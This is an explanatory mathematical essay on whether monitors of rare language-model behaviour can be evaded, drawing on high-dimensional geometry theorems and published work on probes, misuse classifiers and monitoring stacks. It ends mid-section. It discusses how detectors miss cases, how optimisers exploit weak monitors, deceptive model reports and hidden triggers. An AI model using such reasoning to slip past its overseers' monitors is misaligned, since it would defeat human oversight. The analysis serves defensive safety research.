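# Are detectors of rare model behaviours inherently easy to evade?

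## What it means for a detector to be easy to evade

A detector, or monitor, is a rule for deciding whether to flag a language model's inputs, its outputs, or the numbers it computes in between. Companies that offer language models to the public run detectors for rare events they badly want to catch, such as a request for help with a nerve agent or a model lying about its work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for the most capable models.

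Some theorems of high-dimensional geometry imply that, in a space with very many dimensions, most members of a small set lie close to its edge. The inputs that a detector of rare behaviour flags form a small set. If a few changes can turn most of them into unflagged inputs, such detectors might be easy to evade however well they are built. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "easy to evade" means.

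### Text classifiers and probes

When someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, a misuse classifier can stop the answer. The classifier is a second language model that reads the exchange alongside the first. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) call this a text monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They write that it can be precise, but each check means running another model, which takes time and money.

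A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Developers train it on activations from honest and dishonest statements, hoping it will learn to tell them apart. It might then detect dishonesty that looks innocent in the text, such as an assistant telling its user "I have booked the table" when the booking failed. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built to detect help with cyberattacks has only about 350,000 adjustable numbers.

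Many systems combine both kinds of detector. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Either kind of detector usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score is flagged.

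### Distance and depth

Suppose a company wants to catch sentences that promise to send a certain file, such as "I will send the file". The *behaviour set* contains all the inputs that really have the property the detector is meant to find, here every sentence that makes the promise. The company's crude detector flags any sentence containing the word "send", and those sentences make up its *flagged set*. The *missed set* contains the inputs in the behaviour set that the detector does not flag, such as "You will have the file by noon". The detector also flags sentences outside the behaviour set, such as "Did Anna send the file?", which promises nothing.

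To say that one input is near another, we need a way to count the changes between them. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. "I will send the file" and "I will read the file" are at Hamming distance 1 if we count in words and 2 if we count in letters. The *edit distance* is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It also covers strings of different lengths, such as "I will send the file" and "I will not send the file", which differ by one inserted word. For strings of equal length, the edit distance is at most the Hamming distance, and sometimes much less. For example, "please send the file now" and "now please send the file" differ at all five word positions, so their Hamming distance is 5, but their edit distance is 2 because moving "now" takes one deletion and one insertion.

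The *depth* of a flagged input is the number of changes needed to take it out of the flagged set. Under the crude rule, "I will send the file" has depth 1, and "Send the form and I will send the file" has depth 2 because "send" occurs twice.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a detector easy to evade may mean any of the following.

- (a) An unflagged input lies nearby. In other words, depth is small.
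- (b) A nearby unflagged input still has the behaviour, so it belongs to the missed set.
- (c) An adversary with given knowledge and a given number of tries can find such an input.

If we replace the crude rule with a perfect one, it flags exactly the sentences that promise to send the file. It flags "I will send the file" but not "I will not send the file". These sentences differ by one word, so claim (a) holds about as strongly as it can. But the second sentence doesn't evade the detector, because it doesn't make the promise, and a perfect detector's missed set is empty. The depth is small here because one word can reverse the meaning of an English sentence.

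The crude rule still flags both sentences, which is also a mistake. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this kind of mistake on classifiers proven to be robust. Small changes to an input altered its class according to human labellers, but the classifier's verdict provably did not change. So a developer cannot simply aim for as much depth as possible.

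Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) formalise the difference between (a) and (b) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Let h(x) be a classifier's verdict on an input x, c(x) the truth, and x′ the changed input. Much of the literature counts an attack as successful if the verdict changes, h(x′) ≠ h(x). Diochnos and colleagues argue for requiring that the verdict on the new input be wrong, h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Claim (b) is narrower still, because it counts only misses, not false alarms. If h is always right, no change to the input can produce a wrong verdict, though a single change may flip the verdict.

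Their worked case is a checklist, a rule that flags a string of zeros and ones only when every bit on some list is 1. Every flagged string then has depth 1, however long the list, because switching off any listed bit changes the verdict. If the list is correct, these shallow inputs are harmless to the defender. The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction, so that measuring only changes of verdict makes a rule seem far more robust than it is. Suppose the rule lists 40 bits when the truth depends on only 4 of them. For a random string, their formulas give an average of about 20 flips to change the verdict, but at most 5 to reach a string that the rule gets wrong.

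Claim (c) introduces the adversary. A definition that begins "there exists a nearby input" doesn't account for the work of finding one, which Diochnos and colleagues note may be computationally infeasible. They also distinguish what an adversary can consult (the classifier, the ground truth, the distribution of inputs) from how, since some adversaries have a full description and others can only submit queries and see the answers. In practice, someone with a copy of the detector can keep testing candidates in private, while a chatbot customer learns only whether a reply arrives and may lose the account after a few bad guesses.

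### Rare among what?

A thing is rare when it has small probability under some distribution, and three quite different distributions turn up in this subject.

One way to measure rarity is against all possible strings. If every string is equally likely, promises to send a file are vanishingly rare, but so are grammatical sentences. Theorems often start from a distribution like this because it makes the mathematics tractable.

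How rare a behaviour is in real traffic, the messages that users send, depends heavily on what one counts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of the total in real deployments, which is hardly rare. Requests for help with a nerve agent must be a tiny part of that 8%.

The remaining distribution is over what a model writes. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the probability that a model's output is catastrophic, given a fixed distribution of inputs. In one example, a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active together, each of which is active with probability 1/100. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, and sampling would almost certainly never find a case. Much larger probabilities can still look negligible in a test. *Weighted Ensemble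 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a behaviour with probability one in a million may occur thousands of times a day at current scales of use.

Each of these probabilities depends on the inputs the model receives as well as on the behaviour. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) warned that failures too rare to sample can become much more likely when the inputs change. Hilton's example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

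### Why developers choose strict thresholds

Suppose a service handles 10 million chats, of which 100 are misuse. Its detector has a true positive rate of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the misuse, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless chat in a thousand. The detector therefore flags 95 misuse chats and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct.

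In general, if a share π of inputs has the behaviour, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With π at 8%, the same detector would have a precision of nearly 99%. With π at one in 100,000, as in the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before even half of the flags were correct.

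Published tests tend to hide how many false alerts a detector raises when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, which is the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case (guessing would give 0.5). At an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

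False flags interrupt users and add to reviewers' work, even when a reviewer later clears them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway, even though those exchanges would have ended harmlessly. False flags need to be even rarer when a classifier blocks replies outright. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system at Anthropic refused 0.38% of real traffic, a rate that limited its use, and that its successor flags 0.05%. On 10 million chats, those rates would produce 38,000 and 5,000 flags.

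Developers therefore raise the threshold, which shrinks the set of flagged inputs but can also make the detector miss many more real cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The flagged set is very small by design, and the geometric argument applies to small sets.

### Small sets in many dimensions

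In a three-dimensional ball with a radius of one metre, the outermost centimetre holds about 3% of the volume. In n dimensions, volume grows as the n-th power of the radius, so the part inside that layer is 0.99ⁿ of the whole. The layer therefore holds 63% of the volume in 100 dimensions and all but 0.004% in 1,000 dimensions, where a point picked at random from the ball is almost certainly within a centimetre of the surface.

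In ordinary space, no shape has a smaller share of its volume near its surface than a ball of equal volume. This follows from an *isoperimetric inequality*, which is a lower bound on how much a set of a given size must grow when we add every point within a given distance of it. Among sets of equal volume in ordinary space, the ball grows least.

*Concentration of measure* is the related property that, under some high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that is not extremely small. For example, of all the strings that could record 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, about 1% contain 5,117 heads or more. Half contain at least 5,000 heads, so they are at most 117 changes away from that 1%. The isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, on which Diochnos and colleagues rely, implies that this is essentially the worst case. For any set containing 1% of the strings, half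 of all strings are within about 117 changes of the set, and 99% are within about twice that number.

A detector's unflagged set is large, so nearly every point in the space, including most flagged points, is within a few changes of it. This is the geometric case for claim (a). It holds for coin tosses and similar distributions, but Diochnos and colleagues say that results like theirs do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. We also cannot tell from the number of changes whether the behaviour survived them.

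### How much robustness does monitoring need?

People who rely on monitoring disagree about how much this should worry them. Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argued that a company can tolerate detectors that miss many harmful queries, provided that it keeps the model on its own servers and has people review what the monitor flags. In his example, staff audit the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to a model with biological knowledge, and each harmful query from a competent adversary has a 95% chance of getting past this check. If building a weapon takes 100 such queries, the chance that all of them get past is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Otherwise the company catches at least one, which is enough for it to ban the adversary and call the police. The defence would therefore still work even if all three claims were true of a typical query.

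The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the adversary needs 100 queries. If five were enough, the same monitor would catch the adversary only about 23% of the time. One commenter on the post objected that a model that surpasses human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of answers, and would also attract better-funded attackers. Greenblatt agreed that this seemed right, but thought that models might reach that point only after AI had already transformed the world. He also said that if a couple of hundred people tried, one would probably succeed by luck, and proposed that the company shut down the service or tighten its checks once more than three investigations were open.

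The plan also assumes, less obviously, that the 100 chances of being caught are independent. An adversary who has found one reliable way past the monitor can use it every time, so further queries add no risk. Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan fails against someone who can consistently bypass the monitoring models. He hopes that bans will stop adversaries before they can learn how by trial and error, so the plan depends on claim (c) being false.

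Relying on human review to prevent evasion looks worse when the adversary is a training process. Many proposals for making AI systems safe have a helper model score the main model's behaviour, and train the main model to score well. This training searches, over a very large number of tries, for whatever the helper rates highly, including behaviour that it wrongly rates as good. An outside attacker can be banned after a failed attempt, but a training run continues. This is a large part of why some people regard weak robustness as a serious danger. In their view, human review may hold off an outsider who has to guess, but it cannot keep pace with an optimiser that queries the detector directly.

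## Why most members of a minority class lie near its edge

The geometric case for claim (a) has so far relied on coin tosses. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a version that holds for every possible classifier of digital images. They presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*. Their theorem is the closest published form of the argument that detectors of rare things are fragile. It also covers text, which, like a digital image, is formally a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet.

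### The setting and the bound

A square image with n pixels on each side has n² pixels. Each pixel has h channels (one for greyscale, three for colour), and each channel takes one of 2^b brightness levels, where b is the bit depth. An image is then a list of N = n²h coordinates. Dai and Gifford give every possible image equal weight. Nearly all of these images look like television static, because picking an image at random means picking every coordinate at random.

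A classifier here is any function that gives each image a label from a finite set, whether it is a neural network or an enormous lookup table. A *class* is the set of images that share a label. Dai and Gifford call a class *interesting* if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images, because a larger class must contain a great deal of static. At most one class can exceed half. A detector sorts inputs into two classes, flagged and unflagged, and its flagged set is interesting in this sense unless it flags more than half of all possible inputs.

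Distance is the Hamming distance, so turning a black pixel white costs the same as nudging its brightness by one level. Depth here means depth within the image's own class. The theorem is:

For any c > 0, fewer than 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class have depth greater than 2 + c√N.

At c = 1 the share is 27%, at c = 1.5 it is 2.2%, and at c = 2 it is 0.07%. Below about c = 0.59 the formula exceeds 1, so the bound is trivial. The number of changes grows with the square root of N, so a smaller fraction of a larger image has to change. The bound doesn't depend on the number of brightness levels or on how the classifier works.

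The bound applies only to the minority class, so an unflagged image may be very far from any flagged one.

### Growing the core

Let S be the interesting class, let k = 2 + c√N, and let the *core* be the images in S with depth greater than k. Suppose, for contradiction, that the core makes up at least a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of S.

We can enlarge the core by adding every image within k changes of it. The enlarged core still fits inside S, because a core image needs more than k changes to leave S. S contains at most half of all images, so the enlarged core does too.

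Dai and Gifford get a lower bound on the core's growth from an isoperimetric inequality for strings over any alphabet, which the mathematician L. H. Harper published in 1999. The inequality compares the core with a series of coin tosses. Suppose the core is a share s of all images, and a coin that lands heads with probability p is tossed N times. Let r be the cut-off for which the chance of at most r heads is s. Then the enlarged core's share of all images is at least the chance of at most r + k heads, for whichever p makes that chance smallest.

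Biased coins are relevant because they describe sets that grow slowly. One such set is formed by listing a fraction p of the brightness levels and including every image with at most r coordinates at listed levels. The number of these coordinates in a random image has the same distribution as the number of heads when a coin with probability p of heads is tossed once per coordinate. Changing one coordinate raises this number by at most one, so adding every image within k changes of the set moves the cut-off only from r to r + k.

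We still need to work out how much the chance increases when the cut-off moves up by k. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that the number of heads falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/N). Suppose the higher cut-off is at the median, so the chance of landing at or below it is at least 1/2. The median is within 1 of the average, so the chance of landing at or below the lower cut-off is at most e^(−2(k−1)²/N). The smaller chance is therefore at most 2e^(−2(k−1)²/N) times the larger one, which is less than 2e^(−2c²) times for our k. Dai and Gifford prove that if the higher cut-off is below the median, the smaller chance is an even smaller fraction of the larger one.

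So the enlargement multiplied the size of the core by more than e^(2c²)/2. If the core had made up at least 2e^(−2c²) of S, the enlarged core would be bigger than S, which contains it. That is impossible, so the core must have made up less than 2e^(−2c²) of S.

With c = 1.5 the multiplier is 45. A core with 2.3% of the class would grow to more than 103% of it.

### A string of 2,500 tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An image with n = 50, one channel and a bit depth of 17 has 2,500 coordinates, each with 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible values. The proof doesn't require brightness levels to have an order, so we can replace them with tokens. The image is then a string of 2,500 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, about the length of a five-page document.

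The square root of 2,500 is 50, so c = 1.5 gives 77 substitutions. For any detector that flags no more than half of these strings, at least 97.7% of the strings it flags are within 77 substitutions of a string it doesn't flag. That many substitutions would change about 3% of the text, whereas two random strings would differ at almost every position. The theorem gives no information for fewer than about 31 substitutions.

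The fraction of tokens that need substituting falls sharply as the text gets longer. With c = 1.5, a 100-token message needs up to 17 substitutions, or 17% of the text, while a million-token input needs about 1,500, or 0.15%.

People who alter a text also insert and delete words, so edit distance is often a more natural measure than Hamming distance. The bound also holds for edit distance, because the edit distance between two strings of equal length never exceeds their Hamming distance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use both distances in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to decide when a model's output nearly matches its training text. They note that more strings lie within a given edit distance than within the same Hamming distance. The additional neighbours can only make it easier to leave the flagged set.

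### How deep a class can be

A cleverly designed detector could do somewhat better than the bound suggests, but the square root would remain. No one can prove a much stronger bound for all classifiers, because Dai and Gifford give an example of a very simple classifier that comes close to the limit.

The classifier adds up the brightness of every coordinate, each between 0 and 1, and calls the image dark if the total is below N/2. Changing one coordinate moves the total by at most 1. A random image's total typically differs from N/2 by some multiple of √N, so most dark images need on the order of √N changes to stop being dark. More exactly, for every c > 0, at least a fraction 1 − 4c of dark images stay dark after any c√N − 2 changes.

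For images with a million coordinates, this means that at least 60% of the dark class withstands any 98 changes. No interesting class of such images can have 60% of its members withstand any 778 changes, by the upper bound, so the best possible number of changes is between the two.

We can build the same rule for text by giving every token a score between 0 and 1 and flagging a string if its total is low. If the scores are spread evenly over the vocabulary, about half of the flagged 2,500-token strings need at least ten substitutions to escape. Inserting or deleting a token also changes the total by at most 1, so the rule resists those edits about equally well. The theorem limits both this rule and one that requires a particular token at a particular position, but any string flagged by the second can escape with one substitution.

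### Rarer sets can be thinner

The bound is the same whether a class contains half of all images or one in a billion. But a detector of rare behaviour flags far less than half of all strings, and the proof suggests that this matters, because the fraction in the core shrinks as the cut-off falls.

Binary strings of length 1,000 show the effect clearly if we flag those with at most 250 ones. A string generated by fair coin tosses has about a 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ chance of being flagged. A flagged string with j ones has depth 251 − j, because we must flip that many zeros to reach 251 ones.

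Strings with exactly 250 ones outnumber those with 249 by about three to one, those with 249 outnumber those with 248 by about the same ratio, and so on. So about two thirds of the flagged strings have exactly 250 ones, and a single flip removes them from the flagged set. Only about 0.4% have 245 or fewer and need more than five flips. For the same 0.4%, Dai and Gifford's general formula gives 58 changes rather than five.

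Less demanding cut-offs produce much thicker sets:

| Flagged strings of 1,000 bits | Share of all strings | Leave with one flip | Need more than five flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 499 ones | 49% | 5% | 75% |
| At most 463 ones | 1% | 16% | 41% |
| At most 250 ones | about 10⁻⁵⁸ | 67% | 0.4% |

A cleverer choice of strings does not help. Harper proved this for binary strings in 1966, with an earlier theorem than the one Dai and Gifford use. Räty (2018) explains in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* that it applies to any number of flips t. We can list all strings by their number of ones, breaking ties by a fixed alphabetical rule. Among all sets of a given size, the set of the first strings on this list grows least when we add everything within t flips. At certain sizes, that set contains exactly the strings with at most r ones, so it is a *Hamming ball*, the set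 of all strings within r flips of a centre, here the string of all zeros.

The lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities* illustrate the theorem with the eight strings of length 3. Suppose we want to choose four of them with as few neighbours outside the set as possible. The four that begin with 0 have four such neighbours, one for each member. The Hamming ball made up of 000, 100, 010 and 001 has only three: 110, 101 and 011.

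The same argument as before takes us from growth to depth. Let A be any set with as many members as the at-most-250 set. Suppose A had more strings of depth above five than there are strings with at most 245 ones. By Harper's theorem, adding everything within five flips of those deep strings would produce more strings than there are with at most 250 ones, and so more than A contains. This is impossible, because everything within five flips of a deep string is already in A. So no set of this size has more than 0.4% of its members deeper than five flips. If a binary detector flags this small a share of strings, nearly all of them are within five flips of a string it doesn't flag, whatever rule it uses.

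This sharper result does not automatically carry over to large vocabularies, where Hamming balls are a poor choice. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, a 1,000-token string in a ball has far more neighbours farther from the centre than closer to it. In a ball of radius 250, the outermost layer contains almost 400,000 times as many strings as the next one in, so substituting one token can move almost any member out of the ball.

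Other sets are thicker. If we divide the vocabulary into two equal halves and treat one half as zeros and the other as ones, we get back the binary set, with the same depths. An unequal division can give a slightly thicker set. If we list two thirds of the tokens and flag strings with at most 416 listed tokens, the flagged set has a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹, a little rarer than the binary set. Yet 65% of its members leave with one substitution, compared with 67% for the binary set, and 0.54% need more than five, compared with 0.38%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the binary limit is false for large vocabularies.

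The mathematics is also harder for larger alphabets. The usual proof for binary strings relies on a single ordering that gives the set with the smallest edge at every size, so each of these sets contains the smaller ones. Gupta, Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Planar lattice subsets with minimal vertex boundary*, note that no such nested sequence exists for larger alphabets. According to Barber and Erde (2017), in *Isoperimetry in Integer Lattices*, Harper got around this by solving a continuous approximation of the problem. That produced the inequality with biased coins, which still implies that nearly all members of sets this rare lie on the edge, although the exact numbers change.

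### The true property has an edge too

Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem applies to human judgement too, so the problem is not specific to detectors.

They imagine a person in a room with a monitor who labels each image or leaves it unlabelled. If an image comes up again, a computer repeats the earlier answer. This arrangement is a classifier, so the theorem covers it. Suppose the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is reasonable because most of them are static. The labelled images then form an interesting class, and a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label.

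Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings. In their example, a sparse drawing laid over a photograph or pure static adds a recognisable parachute while changing few pixels. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision "ought not be robust to small perturbations", because human vision isn't robust to them either. The system should change its answer when people would change theirs.

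Suppose a careful reader decides, for every string of 2,500 tokens, whether it asks for help with a nerve agent. The strings the reader picks out form the behaviour set. This set contains far fewer than half of all strings, so at least 97.7% of its members are within 77 substitutions of a string that makes no such request. A perfect detector flags exactly the strings in this set, so the theorem puts the same limit on it as on a very inaccurate detector.

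*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same issue in text. It makes an explicit assumption about which information in a text is critical, and from this derives a "Human Bound", a limit on how robust the correct label itself can be.

The theorem therefore neither proves nor disproves claim (b), that a nearby unflagged input still has the behaviour. The strings that a detector flags correctly also form a minority class, so nearly all of them have a neighbour outside that class within 77 substitutions. Either this neighbour no longer makes the request, or it does and the detector misses it. The proof counts strings regardless of their meaning, so it doesn't show which of these is the case.

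Proving (b) would require knowing something about where the detector is wrong. There are theorems about the distance to a classifier's nearest mistake, but they apply only if mistakes are common enough.

### What equal counting leaves out

Of the three claims, the theorem proves only (a), that an unflagged input lies nearby. This claim holds for most flagged strings when every string counts equally. Most of those strings are gibberish, which affects the result more than one might expect.

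Suppose a detector flags one 2,500-token request and every string within 100 substitutions of it. The flagged strings exactly 100 substitutions away outnumber those 99 away by about three million to one. So nearly every flagged string is the request with 100 of its tokens replaced at random, and one more substitution takes it out of the flagged set. The theorem holds for this detector, but the request itself, as a person would write it, has depth 101, well above the 77 that suffices for most members.

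Any detector that tolerates some damage to a text will flag a set somewhat like this, because damaged versions of a text vastly outnumber clean ones. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has more than a trillion variants that differ from it by at most two token substitutions. A detector that tolerated no damage would avoid this problem with gibberish, but a single typo would defeat it.

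At c = 1.5, the theorem allows up to 2.2% of the flagged strings to be deeper than 77 substitutions. Readable requests could easily make up a far smaller share than that, so all of them could be among the exceptions. A readable request might still have depth 1 because the detector depends on a single word, but the theorem would not be the reason.

So claim (a) remains unproved for the messages people send. Proving it would require showing that real text is spread out enough for similar geometry to apply. Whether flagged texts lie near the edge also depends on how they were produced. A generator that watermarks its output, by planting a statistical signal in it, can put that text deep inside a rare set.

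The theorem also does not establish claim (c), that an adversary can find an evasion. Its proof shows that the core would outgrow the class, but does not construct an unflagged string. A string of 2,500 tokens has roughly 10⁵⁴² others within 77 substitutions. For most flagged strings, the theorem guarantees that at least one of these is unflagged. An adversary's chances of finding one depend on how many there are, which could be anywhere from one to nearly all of them.

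## Theorems on the distance to a classifier's nearest mistake

For claim (b), we need the distance from a typical input to the nearest one that the detector gets wrong. A second family of theorems puts an upper limit on this distance using little more than ε, the probability that the detector gets a random input wrong. The limits hold for any classifier and any arrangement of its mistakes, but they depend on how the inputs are distributed and weaken as ε shrinks.

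### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task where the right answer is never in doubt. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The researchers trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes when tested on 10 million fresh points from each sphere.

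A deliberate search nevertheless found mistakes close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so the true class stayed the same and the network's answer was wrong. This is the situation claim (b) describes.

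Gilmer and colleagues then proved that no classifier with a similar error rate could have its mistakes much farther from a typical point. Suppose the mistakes make up a share ε of the inner sphere. An isoperimetric inequality for spheres implies that they are farthest from a typical point when they form a *cap*, which contains every point above a certain height, like the region around the North Pole.

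In many dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is usually small and roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 0.10. Since a typical point is near the equator, it is about 0.10 from the cap.

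In general, the average distance is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. This limit grows very slowly as mistakes become rarer. A classifier with a 1% error rate would have to cut it to about one in 600,000 to double the limit. If the network's true error rate was one in ten million, the limit is 0.23, so the measured 0.18 was not far from the best possible.

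The network's design made little difference. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough mistakes for them to measure its error rate, the average distance to a mistake was close to the theoretical limit.

One of the designs amounted to 500 coefficients and made no mistakes if all of them were between 0.59 and 1. It learned such coefficients when training data was unlimited, but with a million training examples, 325 of them ended up outside the range. That network's estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible amount of random testing could have distinguished it from a perfect one.

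Gilmer and colleagues were cautious about real data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but is on average 6.59 away from a random image. The mistakes of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were on average only 1.3 away. So a 1% error rate doesn't force mistakes on digits to be as close as this network's were.

### Why only real mistakes count

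Diochnos and colleagues use an *error-region* definition, which counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's output on the changed input is wrong. They compare it with the usual definition, which requires the output to change, and with a *corrupted-instance* definition, which requires the new output to differ from the correct output for the original input. Only the error-region definition guarantees that the changed input is misclassified. For example, a perfect detector of promises correctly changes its output when "not" is inserted into "I will send the file", but the other two definitions count this as a successful attack.

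The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change was too small to alter the correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider this approximately true of accurate image classifiers, since an imperceptible change to a photograph rarely changes what it depicts. In text, a single "not" can change the correct label, so the choice of definition matters much more.

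### A bound for strings

Diochnos and colleagues proved their bounds for strings of fair coin tosses. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the approach to many other distributions, including every *product distribution*, in which the positions of the string are independent of each other. The positions can hold tokens instead of bits, and some tokens can be more common than others.

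They also point out that the set of mistakes can be any set of undesired inputs. For a detector of rare behaviour, we can choose the missed set, which leaves out false alarms. If this set has probability ε, then all but a share δ of inputs are within

√(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

changes of it, where n is the length of the string.

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to f(x), the number of changes needed to turn x into a missed input. Changing one position of x changes f(x) by at most 1, so under a product distribution f(x) is rarely far from its average. The probability that it is b or more below the average is at most e^(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for b or more above.

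Let a be the average of f. Missed inputs have probability ε, and f is 0 on them, so it is below its average by a. So ε is at most e^(−2a²/n), which rearranges to a ≤ √(n/2) · √ln(1/ε). At most a share δ of inputs have an f that exceeds a by √(n/2) · √ln(1/δ) or more. Adding the two square-root terms gives the bound.

For a string of 2,500 tokens, √(n/2) is 35.4. If the detector misses a harmful input once in a million strings, √ln(1/ε) is 3.72. To cover 99% of strings, we set δ = 0.01, so √ln(1/δ) is 2.15. The bound is about 207 changes, or 8% of the text. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, describe this rate of growth as optimal for product distributions, so a better general bound could improve only the constant factor.

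Independence is an odd assumption for text, where each word depends heavily on the words before it, but it is more natural for a training set, whose examples developers may well draw independently. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same geometry to training sets. If a classifier trained on 10,000 examples has a 1% chance of misjudging a particular input, an adversary can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 300 of the examples with other correctly labelled ones.

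### When mistakes are very rare

The bound grows slowly at first, but it eventually becomes useless. For 2,500 tokens, the distances that cover 99% of strings are:

| Probability of the missed set | Changes needed, at most | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 152 | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 207 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 415 | 17% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 612 | 24% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,772 | 71% |

When ε reaches e^(−2n), the first part of the bound alone equals n, the length of the string. Below this threshold, the bound is larger than the number of positions that could be changed, so it gives no information. For 2,500 tokens, the threshold is about 10⁻²¹⁷¹. With 131,072 equally likely tokens, a set that rare could still contain about 10¹⁰⁶²² strings. If the missed set is empty, ln(1/ε) is infinite and there is no bound.

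The missed set of a rare behaviour is even rarer than the behaviour. If one input in 100,000 has the behaviour and the detector misses 5% of these inputs, ε is one in two million and the bound is 211 changes. If the developer improves the detector until it misses only one in a million of these inputs, the missed set becomes 50,000 times smaller, but the bound rises only to 254. If the tokens in text were independent, making a good detector better would do little to move its mistakes away from typical inputs.

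The bound holds even for the worst arrangement of missed inputs, so the true distance can be far smaller. Suppose a detector misses every string that opens with one particular 20-token request. With 131,072 equally likely tokens, such strings have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰², and the bound gives 619 changes. But replacing the first 20 tokens of any string with that request turns it into a missed input.

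### Typical inputs and harmful inputs

A typical input is harmless, so even if it is near a missed harmful input, the harmful inputs that the detector catches may not be. If those caught inputs make up one input in a million, all of them could be among the 1% that the bound doesn't cover.

Harmful inputs that a detector catches can be farther from the missed set, the harmful inputs it doesn't catch, than typical inputs are. Consider strings of 2,500 fair coin tosses, and suppose a string is harmful if it has at least 1,369 heads or at most 1,131. Each kind has a probability of about one in a million. Suppose the detector catches only the first kind, so the missed set is every string with at most 1,131 heads. A typical string has about 1,250 heads, so it is about 119 changes from the missed set. Every harmful string that the detector catches is at least 238 changes away, about twice as far.

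We can still get a result about the caught inputs by making δ much smaller than their share. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound rises from 207 to 283 changes, and the exceptions can include at most 1% of the caught strings. At least 99% of the caught strings are therefore within 283 changes of a harmful string that the detector misses. This proves a version of claim (b), though only for independent positions and an imperfect detector.

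It is also weaker than it sounds, because 283 tokens are 11% of a 2,500-token text, enough for a couple of paragraphs. An adversary who can change that many tokens could write a new harmful request into a shopping list. The nearby missed input has the behaviour, but it need not be a version of the original request. By comparison, Dai and Gifford's theorem shows that most flagged strings are within 77 substitutions of an unflagged string, but the unflagged string may be harmless.

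### Data from a smooth generator

A program may be able to generate images from independent random numbers, even though the pixels of an image are not independent. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes a generator that turns d independent random numbers, each from a normal distribution, into an image. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

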